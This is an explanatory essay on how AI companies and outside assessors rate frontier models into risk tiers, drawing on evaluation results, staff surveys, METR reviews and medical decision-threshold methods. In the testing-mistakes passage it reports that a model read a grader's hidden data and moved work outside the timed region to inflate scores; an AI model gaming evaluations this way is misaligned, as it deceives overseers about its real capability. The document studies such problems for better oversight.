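A test score depends partly on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. In one of Anthropic's research tests, models try to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip. Anthropic treats making the kernel 4 times as fast as equivalent to one hour of human work, 200 times as eight hours, and 300 times as forty hours. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes results for one model under two scaffolds.

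| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up | Highest mark passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252× | 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× | 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399× | 40 hours |

With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor and missed the eight-hour mark. With the experimental one, it passed the forty-hour mark and beat the newer Mythos Preview's score with standard tools. Two competent teams could therefore have ranked these models in opposite orders. The figures are best results rather than averages, so luck may explain part of the difference. Anthropic did not use them to decide the model's tier, but any test used for that purpose would have the same problem.

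The number of attempts can also affect which tier assessors choose. Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a team that tried once would have a 70% chance of seeing no success. That chance falls to 34% with three attempts and about 3% with ten. A team with a small computing budget could therefore report in good faith that the model can't complete the attack.

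Testers also have to choose which result counts. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from several versions of a model. For a task that involves designing RNA sequences, it compares the model's average score with the threshold. A model with uneven results could reach a threshold on its best attempt but not on average.

Mistakes in testing can push a score either way. Anthropic discovered that its software had limited models to 200,000 tokens (units of text) at a time, even when they could handle a million, which could have lowered their scores. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the new scores did not change its earlier decisions. In one test, Mythos Preview found the data a grader would use to check its forecasts and trained a forecasting model on them. In another, it moved the calculations outside the part the software was timing. Anthropic excluded these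 runs after checking the transcripts, but a team that looked only at the final scores would have overrated the model.

Outside assessors can only use the evidence a company gives them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has worked with very different levels of access. Its October 2026 review of misalignment risk, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private data. Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but can't repeat the assessment.

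### The staff surveys

Assessors rely more on judgement once models score too high for tests to rule out a capability. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The designer of one internal set of research tasks had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer show that the model fell short of that level.

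Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff on whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic's risk report, none of them believed the model met this threshold. They thought it could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. People in different jobs may have gained different amounts, but such a wide range also suggests that they were not all measuring the same thing.

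METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how the survey arrived at "none". Five of the 16 had initially chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that 15 people considered the threshold unlikely and one had not answered.

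Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview and did not follow up.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| First answers that did not rule the model out | 5 | 5 (one said it was already a replacement, four gave it a 50% chance within three months) |
| Follow-up | With those five people | None |
| Result after follow-up | 15 "unlikely", one without a direct answer | Not applicable |
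| Anthropic's decision | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

The first answers were almost the same, at 31% and 28%, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable. Perhaps staff had become more demanding, or perhaps samples this small are too noisy to show the difference. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would have lowered the second figure as well. It probably would have, but following up only with people who gave high answers is almost certain to lower the figure. It would miss anyone who answered "unlikely" because they had imagined too difficult a threshold.

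METR's most serious complaint about the questions was that the lowest possible answer, "unlikely", covered any probability below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. All 16 people could have put the chance at 40%, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

METR's experience running controlled trials with software developers also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. It had smaller concerns about the survey's sample size and framing. Participants read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the higher level in or out, and the main question appeared under a label about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five people hard, though it saw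 only summaries of those conversations. It recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording, and either adding an answer option for chances below 1% or letting participants enter any percentage.

In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk". If METR had had only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A study that recorded only the final ratings would show full agreement, even though METR rejected much of the report's argument.

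METR prepared an updated review expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and clarify that the question had referred to "modest" improvements in scaffolding. By April, Anthropic was instead relying mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who concluded from conversations with staff and observations of their work that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic called this an informed decision but said it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". It published examples of the model's failures, including a technical tutorial in which a user kept finding factual errors after twice asking for it to be checked. Because these examples were chosen to illustrate weaknesses, they don't show how often the model fails.

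The threshold also depends on a judgement about causes, because it concerns faster AI progress plausibly caused by automation. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted. Anthropic attributed the extra gain to factors other than automation, but was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Another assessor could accept the same trend but reject that explanation.

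### When the same evidence supports two readings

According to Webull, Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company still placed its models below the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than before.

METR then examined a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is close to a second rating, although finding it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold is weaker than deciding that they had.

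More evidence did not settle the question. METR wrote that much of the material Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain. When the evidence is this ambiguous, forcing every assessor to choose a side would make the rating look more certain than it is.

Direct measurements of AI's work could at least reduce the reliance on opinion. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. Campbell (2026) reported the main figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Assessors would still need to agree on what counts as leading a piece of work and how the share relates to the threshold. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before,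 the total would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. But Claude may also speed up the work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be higher.

Assessors have less need to agree on exactly where a model falls if a company responds the same way on both sides of a tier boundary. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 fell below its research threshold. That judgement was, by its own account, uncomfortably subjective, and the company did not rely on it alone. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage, having committed to reports that met the higher tier's standard so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". This approach is practical when the response is a report, but much harder to accept when the response is a halt to development.

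### A double-rating study

Researchers could measure agreement between assessors with a reliability study like those in medicine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which one outside organization assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reliability study would need several outside teams to assess the same models without seeing each other's ratings.

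A realistic first study would have five teams rate the same twelve models. The models should be a mix of old and new, with several close to a boundary between tiers. Organisers would give every team the same file on each model, containing test scores, the tools and number of attempts behind each score, transcripts, trial results and known errors. The file would leave out the company's own rating and, as far as possible, the model's name. Some assessors would still recognise a well-known model, so they should record which model they think it is.

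The study could separate the sources of disagreement by changing one thing at a time.

| Comparison | Definition | Evidence | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same for all teams | Same file | Disagreement in judgement |
| Own testing | Same for all teams | Same file, plus each team's own tests | How much differences in testing add |
| Different policies | Each team uses a different company's policy | Same file | How much differences in definitions add |

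Teams would remember their earlier ratings, so each comparison needs different models or different teams. With few models available, it would make sense to run the baseline comparison first.

The teams should rate the parts of a definition before choosing a tier. For OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, they could separately rate how well defended the targets were, how many critical systems the model broke into, how severe the flaws were and how much people helped the model. If the teams agreed on everything except whether two systems count as "many", OpenAI could fix the problem by replacing the word with a number. In its review of the February report, METR similarly graded five of Anthropic's claims separately. It agreed with four and remained uncertain about whether the limits on Opus 4.6 were enough to show that the overall risk was low.

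For the overall tiers, the researchers could calculate weighted kappa. These are invented results for two of the teams.

| | Team B: below High | Team B: High | Team B: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: below High | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Team A: High | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Team A: Critical | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The teams agree on nine of the twelve models and never differ by more than one tier. With quadratic weights, kappa is about 0.79. The usual formula for its uncertainty gives a 95% interval from about 0.54 to the maximum of 1, but that formula is unreliable with so few cases. Both teams rated four of the models below High. If Team B had rated just one of those four Critical, kappa would have fallen to 0.53.

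With 48 models and the same pattern of answers, the interval would narrow to about 0.67 to 0.91. Adding older models is the easiest way to increase the number, but many would be clearly below every threshold and so reveal little about agreement near a boundary. Adding teams would show whether one team was unusually strict or lenient, but it would not make up for having too few models.

The researchers should publish the full table and count the disagreements at each tier boundary, because safeguards change at those boundaries. In the invented results, the teams disagree about two models at the boundary of High and one at the boundary of Critical. The disagreement at Critical could determine whether a company has to stop development, but it lowers kappa no more than a one-step disagreement at High does.

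The work required is a serious obstacle. METR's official review of one section of Anthropic's February report took from March 6 to April 27. Five teams rating twelve models would have to complete 60 assessments, so the study would need standardized files and would have to cover only one area, such as cybersecurity.

Confidentiality should be easier to handle. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from the November assessment but let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. Companies could likewise keep the files private and allow publication of the ratings. They would need to agree to this before the teams began, because a company with a veto over a reliability study could block the results if the teams disagreed with its own rating. Anthropic had a veto over METR's earlier review but did not use it.

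## Where should a threshold for action be set?

Two teams can agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to act. Doctors have the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In 1975 the physicians Pauker and Kassirer described a general way to set the threshold for treatment, based on how bad it would be to treat a patient without the disease and how bad it would be not to treat one who has it.

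### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor has no more tests to run and thinks that a patient has a disease with probability *p*. The doctor can treat or wait, and the patient may be sick or healthy, so there are four possible results. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give each result a value: U₁ for treating a sick patient, U₂ for treating a healthy one, U₃ for not treating a sick patient and U₄ for not treating a healthy one. The expected values are

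treat: pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂

wait: pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄

The benefit of treating when it is needed, B, is U₁ − U₃. The cost of treating needlessly, C, is U₄ − U₂. Treating is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + B)

If C is 1 and B is 99, the threshold is 1%. At that risk, a doctor would treat 99 healthy people for each sick one, and the total harm to the healthy would equal the benefit to the sick. If C, the harm from needless treatment, were 11 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 10%.

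For an AI model, C is what people lose when a company restricts a harmless model, and B is the harm that the restriction averts when the model is dangerous. People lose little when a company logs a model's activity, so even a small chance of danger can justify logging. They lose far more when it halts development, so halting requires a higher probability of danger or a much larger B. This is a good argument for several tiers with different responses.

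Finding values for C and B is difficult even in medicine. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best method, and the threshold varies with how ill the patient is and how heavily the patient and doctor weigh each risk. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors seldom use the model because its thresholds look implausibly different from the ones they follow in practice.

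They think one cause is that people apply the formula to the wrong cases. Sometimes the "disease" is the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. The formula then counts the clot twice, once in the probability and once in the values. For these cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues set a threshold for the risk of the event:

risk threshold = harm from treatment / share of events that treatment prevents

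*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

The same is true of AI safeguards. A filter that stops 90% of harmful uses is worth adding at a lower level of risk than an equally costly filter that stops 10%. The right threshold therefore depends on the safeguard as well as the model, and a tier based only on capability cannot account for the safeguard.

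### False alarms when danger is rare

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few cases are dangerous. Suppose 2% of cases are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 1,000 cases, it would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so 98 of its 116 alarms would be false.

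| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. If 20% of cases were dangerous, 69% of the same test's alarms would be correct.

Whether a 16% probability justifies action depends on the treatment threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it makes sense to act on every alarm, even though five in six are false. Without an alarm, the risk falls to about 0.2%, so waiting is better. With a threshold of 20%, a single alarm doesn't justify action. A second alarm from a test with the same accuracy would raise the probability to 62%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Two evaluations of the same AI model could easily err for the same reason, for example because the model performs differently when it recognizes a test.

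A test is useful only if it can move the probability across the treatment threshold. A National Academies Press report describes a heart patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would skip the test because they would treat the patient either way.

Pauker and Kassirer later derived two more thresholds from this idea in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. For a harmless, free test with the accuracy given above and a treatment threshold of 1%, the two thresholds are about 0.1% and 8%.

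Anthropic was in a similar position with Claude Mythos 5, which it planned to put in the lower biological tier unless it found strong evidence against doing so. If the company was right about the risk, more testing at that boundary had little value.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The treatment threshold also makes it possible to compare tests by how much good they do. A threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who uses it considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit uses this ratio as an exchange rate between cancers found and needless biopsies:

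net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of men with a raised marker for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have aggressive cancer. A second test has 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Out of 1,000 men, it would flag 40 of the 100 men with aggressive cancer and 90 of the other 900. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men at three thresholds.

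| Threshold | Needless biopsies worth one cancer found | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy after a positive test | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 53 | 35 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 18 | 0 |

A net benefit of 30 is as good as finding 30 cancers with no needless biopsies. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, with one line for each strategy. In this example, the lines for "everyone" and "positive test" cross at about 7%. A doctor whose threshold is lower should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

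The method would suit AI because people who weigh missed dangers and needless delays differently could use the same chart. A regulator worried about catastrophe could look at low thresholds, and a company worried about delay could look at higher ones. If one evaluation did best across the whole range of thresholds, they could agree to use it without settling their disagreement.

A decision curve requires a count of true and false positives, and nobody has such a count for catastrophic AI risk. Vickers and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 40% is useless for a decision if nobody knows whether 40% is high. AI test scores are even harder to use because they are not probabilities. Someone must first work out what a score of 0.60 on a biology benchmark, for example, implies about the chance of harm.

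### Two hospital warning scores

Hospitals use warning scores to find patients who may be about to get much worse, for example from sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. The quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA) gives one point each for confusion or reduced alertness, systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and 22 or more breaths a minute. Two or more points count as a positive result.

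Researchers based the score on hospital records. *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016) evaluated criteria for an international task force that was redefining sepsis. Its abstract describes 1.3 million patient encounters at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania. The researchers picked out the patients with suspected infection, compared how well different criteria identified those at risk, and checked the results in four other datasets.

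The right cut-off depends on the level of risk at which action becomes worthwhile, as well as on predictive accuracy. In *Comparison of qSOFA and SIRS for predicting adverse outcomes of patients*, the share of patients who died in hospital was 0% with no points, 7% with one, 18% with two and 45% with three. Two points would be a sensible cut-off for a treatment worth giving at a 10% risk of death, but one point would be better if the treatment were worth giving at 5%.

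The same cut-off also performed very differently across patient groups. In that study, which used scores from the eight hours before patients entered intensive care, a score of two or more identified 90% of those who died, with a specificity of 42%. *Performance of the quick Sequential (sepsis-related) Organ Failure Assessment score* pooled many studies of patients outside intensive care and found a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 83%. Patients on their way to intensive care are already very ill, which probably explains much of the difference.

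The pooled analysis also covered SIRS, an older set of criteria based on signs of inflammation, which had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 29%. The two scores were about equally good at ranking patients by risk. The chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived was 74% for qSOFA and 71% for SIRS, and the difference was not significant. But they are very different as alarms. If 100 of 1,000 patients will die, SIRS would flag 86 of them, along with 639 of the 900 who will survive.

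| | Deaths flagged | Deaths missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| qSOFA | 51 | 49 | 153 |
| SIRS | 86 | 14 | 639 |

SIRS flags 35 more of the patients who will die, but it also raises 486 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra patient. It is the better screen for anyone willing to accept that ratio, which seems reasonable if a first alarm leads only to a closer look.

Later sepsis guidelines preferred more sensitive tools. *Performance of the National Early Warning Score 2 for diagnosing bacterial sepsis* reports that the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines advised against screening with qSOFA because it could miss critically ill patients. The 2026 edition, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, recommends SIRS or one of three early warning scores over qSOFA as a single screening tool. NEJM Clinician attributes this to qSOFA's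 lower sensitivity.

A patient's risk can still be high after a negative result. *Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings* calculates that if a patient has a 40% chance of severe sepsis, a positive result on the qSOFA score raises it to 67% and a negative one lowers it only to 28%. A doctor who treats whenever the chance is at least 20% would therefore treat after either result. The score is a poor screen, but it has some prognostic validity because it separates patients by their risk of death.

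The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), one of the recommended alternatives, dates from 2012 and was substantially revised in 2017. Nurses add up points for breathing rate, oxygen level, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, and the total determines the response.

| NEWS total | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Repeat the measurements at least every 12 hours |
| 1 to 4 | Repeat them at least every 4 to 6 hours; a nurse decides whether the patient needs more |
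| 5 or 6 | Urgent review by a clinician, with measurements at least every hour |
| 7 or more | Emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills, with continuous monitoring |

A single very abnormal measurement also leads to an urgent review, even if the total score is low. Less demanding responses start at lower scores, in line with the treatment threshold. A false alarm at a score of 3 takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, while one at 7 takes specialists away from other patients.

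*Recent advances in early screening and diagnosis of sepsis* describes a study in which NEWS predicted deaths from sepsis in hospital better than qSOFA did. The evidence that using a warning score helps patients is weaker. The Society of Critical Care Medicine suggests that ambulance crews use a standard sepsis screening tool, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Hospital records alone cannot show whether using a score helps, because of the treatment paradox. Researchers could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing which hospitals adopt a score first, then comparing deaths between hospitals with and without it.

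### Expected harm from cyberattacks

To apply a treatment threshold to AI, someone has to estimate how much harm a model would add. Anterola and colleagues' formula, attempts × chance of success × harm per success, can be used to calculate the added harm and trace it to changes in each factor. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success causes $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million a year, so AI adds $25 million a year.

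The extra attempts and the higher success rate would each add $10 million in harm on their own. The other $5 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often. A safeguard that prevented 80% of the added harm would save $20 million a year, and would be worth having if it cost less than that.

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to a public release of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Their central estimate was $67.9 billion of added harm a year. To keep that harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what a public release would create.

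These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the values for how much AI helps each type of attacker, and they counted no benefit from defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing and basic malware, where defensive AI may be strongest, but excluding these crimes would still leave about $18 billion. The assumed effect of AI would have to be almost 70 times too large for the true total to be below $1 billion, so the conclusion that a public release exceeds that amount is much firmer than the estimate.

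The $1 billion threshold is a weaker part of the argument. It comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. A million frauds of $1,000 cost as much in total as one $1 billion attack on a power grid, but people may reasonably want a stricter threshold for the attack.

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum threshold that does not rely on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate "distinguishable from zero". To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate would have to be above zero. With the interval they chose, however, a single success is enough, so the chance of crossing the threshold depends on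 the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. Cyber researchers can check their estimates against breach reports, records of software flaws and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful count of attempts, no observed success rate for a complete modern attack, and only a hypothetical number of casualties. Experts can estimate each quantity, but they have no record of outcomes to check their estimates against.

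A threshold is also hard to set because an attack has several stages. Anterola and colleagues divide it into six, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If planning already succeeds half the time, perfect planning advice can at most double the overall chance of success. Physical work and hands-on skill are the main obstacles at later stages, and current tests measure those stages poorly.

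Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also underestimate the risk, because some stages have alternative routes and an attacker needs only one to work. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory automation may weaken the physical obstacles, so an estimate that is right today could soon be too low.

Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers every stage of an attack, has been checked by several groups and still leaves room for models to improve. They therefore describe what a future threshold would need. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with ranges for their uncertainty, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold might be a doubling of the chance of success, but only if the uplift came at the stages that now hold attackers back, and not just from better answers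 to planning questions.

### Tiers of risk or tiers of capability

Most companies' tiers describe what a model can do, although Google's weapons and cyber tiers refer to expected harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting organized by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues for basing tiers on expected harm. A company would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, put the model in a tier, and add safeguards until the remaining risk was acceptable.

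One advantage of risk tiers is that they can reflect who uses a model and how well its safeguards work. A model could move up a tier after its release if someone found a new way around its safeguards. With a common unit of harm, governments could also add up the risk from all companies, which they cannot do with a list of capabilities.

Other industries already use numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation standard that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The paper argues that when thresholds aren't linked to specific harms, AI companies find it harder to justify their safeguards or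 decide how strong they should be.

The main reply is that capability is easier to measure. Caputo and colleagues concede that capability tests are relatively simple and avoid the uncertainty of estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates. AI risk estimates, by contrast, are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that exist often come from expert opinion.

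Biology supports this reply, since a risk tier there would rest on quantities that nobody can check. Risk tiers also give a company more room to choose convenient assumptions. A company that wanted a lower tier could assume that few attackers would try to use its model, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Outsiders could at least repeat a capability test if they had access to the model.

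Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical risk tiers where the data allow, as in cybersecurity, then tiers based on harmful scenarios, and capability tiers only where neither is possible. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that many companies use, in which crossing a capability threshold triggers a closer assessment, and a second threshold, for the risk that remains after safeguards, determines whether the company can release the model. Companies thus use capability, which is easier to measure than the remaining risk, to decide when a closer assessment is needed. This works only if the capability threshold is low enough to catch dangerous models early, just as a first screen for sepsis must be sensitive.

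The second threshold also needs a baseline. Some companies compare a model with the tools that existed at a fixed date, and others with what is available now. Suppose a company may release any model that adds less than $30 million of expected harm a year to what is already available. Ten models that each add $25 million would all pass, although together they add $250 million. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids it, but could hold back a careful company after less careful rivals have already released similar models.

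Setting the treatment threshold requires estimating what people lose when a company withholds a harmless model. Caputo and colleagues agree that these lost benefits should count, but consider them too hard to measure for now and recommend concentrating on harm. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. But any threshold implies a weighting of missed dangers against needless halts, even if no one states it. A company that halts work once the chance of danger reaches 5% is acting as if a missed danger were 19 times as bad as a needless halt.

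Because measurements are uncertain, Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, which set the score that triggers action below the true boundary. They want larger buffers where measurement is less precise and where the tier is more dangerous. Suppose the boundary is a score of 0.60 and a model's measured score typically differs from its true ability by about 0.05. Acting at 0.52 would catch about 95% of models whose true ability is exactly at the boundary, compared with half if the company acted at 0.60. But it would also needlessly restrict about 73% of models whose true ability is 0.55, up from 16%. The right buffer size depends on how many needless restrictions people would accept to avoid missing one dangerous model.

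## What have companies done when a model reached a tier?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both placed models in tiers that called for stronger safeguards. These cases help show whether the tiers are actionable, because outsiders can compare what each company had planned, what it decided and what it then changed. Often the company concluded only that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

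### "Met" and "cannot rule out"

Suppose a company counts a threshold as met if there is at least a 90% probability that the model is over it, and as ruled out if that probability is below 5%. The company could act only when the threshold is met, or act unless the threshold is ruled out.

| Probability that the model is over the threshold | Act only if met | Act unless ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
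| 30% | No extra safeguards | Safeguards |
| 95% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The rules differ only for the uncertain model. The first requires anyone who wants safeguards to show that the model is dangerous, while the second requires the company to show that the model is safe enough to go without them. If a test is too crude to move the probability away from 30%, the model gets safeguards only under the second rule, so that rule gives a company that wants to avoid them a reason to build a better test.

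The second rule amounts to a low treatment threshold. But a cautious assessor can refuse to rule out almost anything, so the rule is vague unless someone states how low the probability must be to rule something out.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's policy required a higher level of safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. The second condition was in the policy before any of Anthropic's models triggered it. The company also started building the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, early. According to the same report, its newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards, but the company expected that a model soon might.

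In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not determined whether the model required them, but it had ruled out the need for anything stronger. Alongside Opus 4, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the older ASL-2 protections.

Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and protected their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against opportunistic theft. For Opus 4 it added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. It also paid people to find "jailbreaks", or ways around the safeguards, and set up monitoring to catch them in use. It used more than 100 security controls, mainly against sophisticated attackers other than states. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's secure systems.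 Because the weights are so large, copying them out would take a long time, which gives the company a better chance of noticing a theft.

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together but protected them differently, which is good evidence that the tier changed what the company did. There is less evidence on whether the safeguards' benefits outweighed their drawbacks. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers substantially reduced jailbreaking and moderately increased computing costs, but the company expected them to block some legitimate questions. Anthropic designed them to stop extended help with a weapons project and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

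Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By 2026, it presumed that Claude Mythos 5 belonged in the lower biological tier unless there was strong evidence to the contrary. A precautionary rating is probably easier to adopt than to drop, because dropping it requires a convincing negative result, which becomes harder to get as models improve.

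### OpenAI's first High ratings

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High tier in biology. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* reported that the company would not release a model above the threshold without strong safeguards. The plan included refusal training, constant automated detection and tests by biothreat experts. OpenAI was already using such measures in existing models, so not all of them resulted from the later rating.

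OpenAI gave its first High rating in July to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution.

The test scores alone would not have required that decision. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one biology benchmark, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. The two scored about the same on several other benchmarks, and *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* judged their performance on dangerous-capability tests to be similar overall, yet OpenAI had not rated o3 High. Perhaps the agent's tools made it more worrying than its scores suggested, or perhaps OpenAI had become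 less willing to rate a borderline model below High.

OpenAI launched the agent with what it called its most comprehensive set of safeguards to date. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes always-on classifiers, monitors that check the model's reasoning, and training to refuse requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence. It also asked how quickly the company could detect and stop someone trying to misuse the agent. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the next month, it gave the reasoning version the same rating for the same reason.

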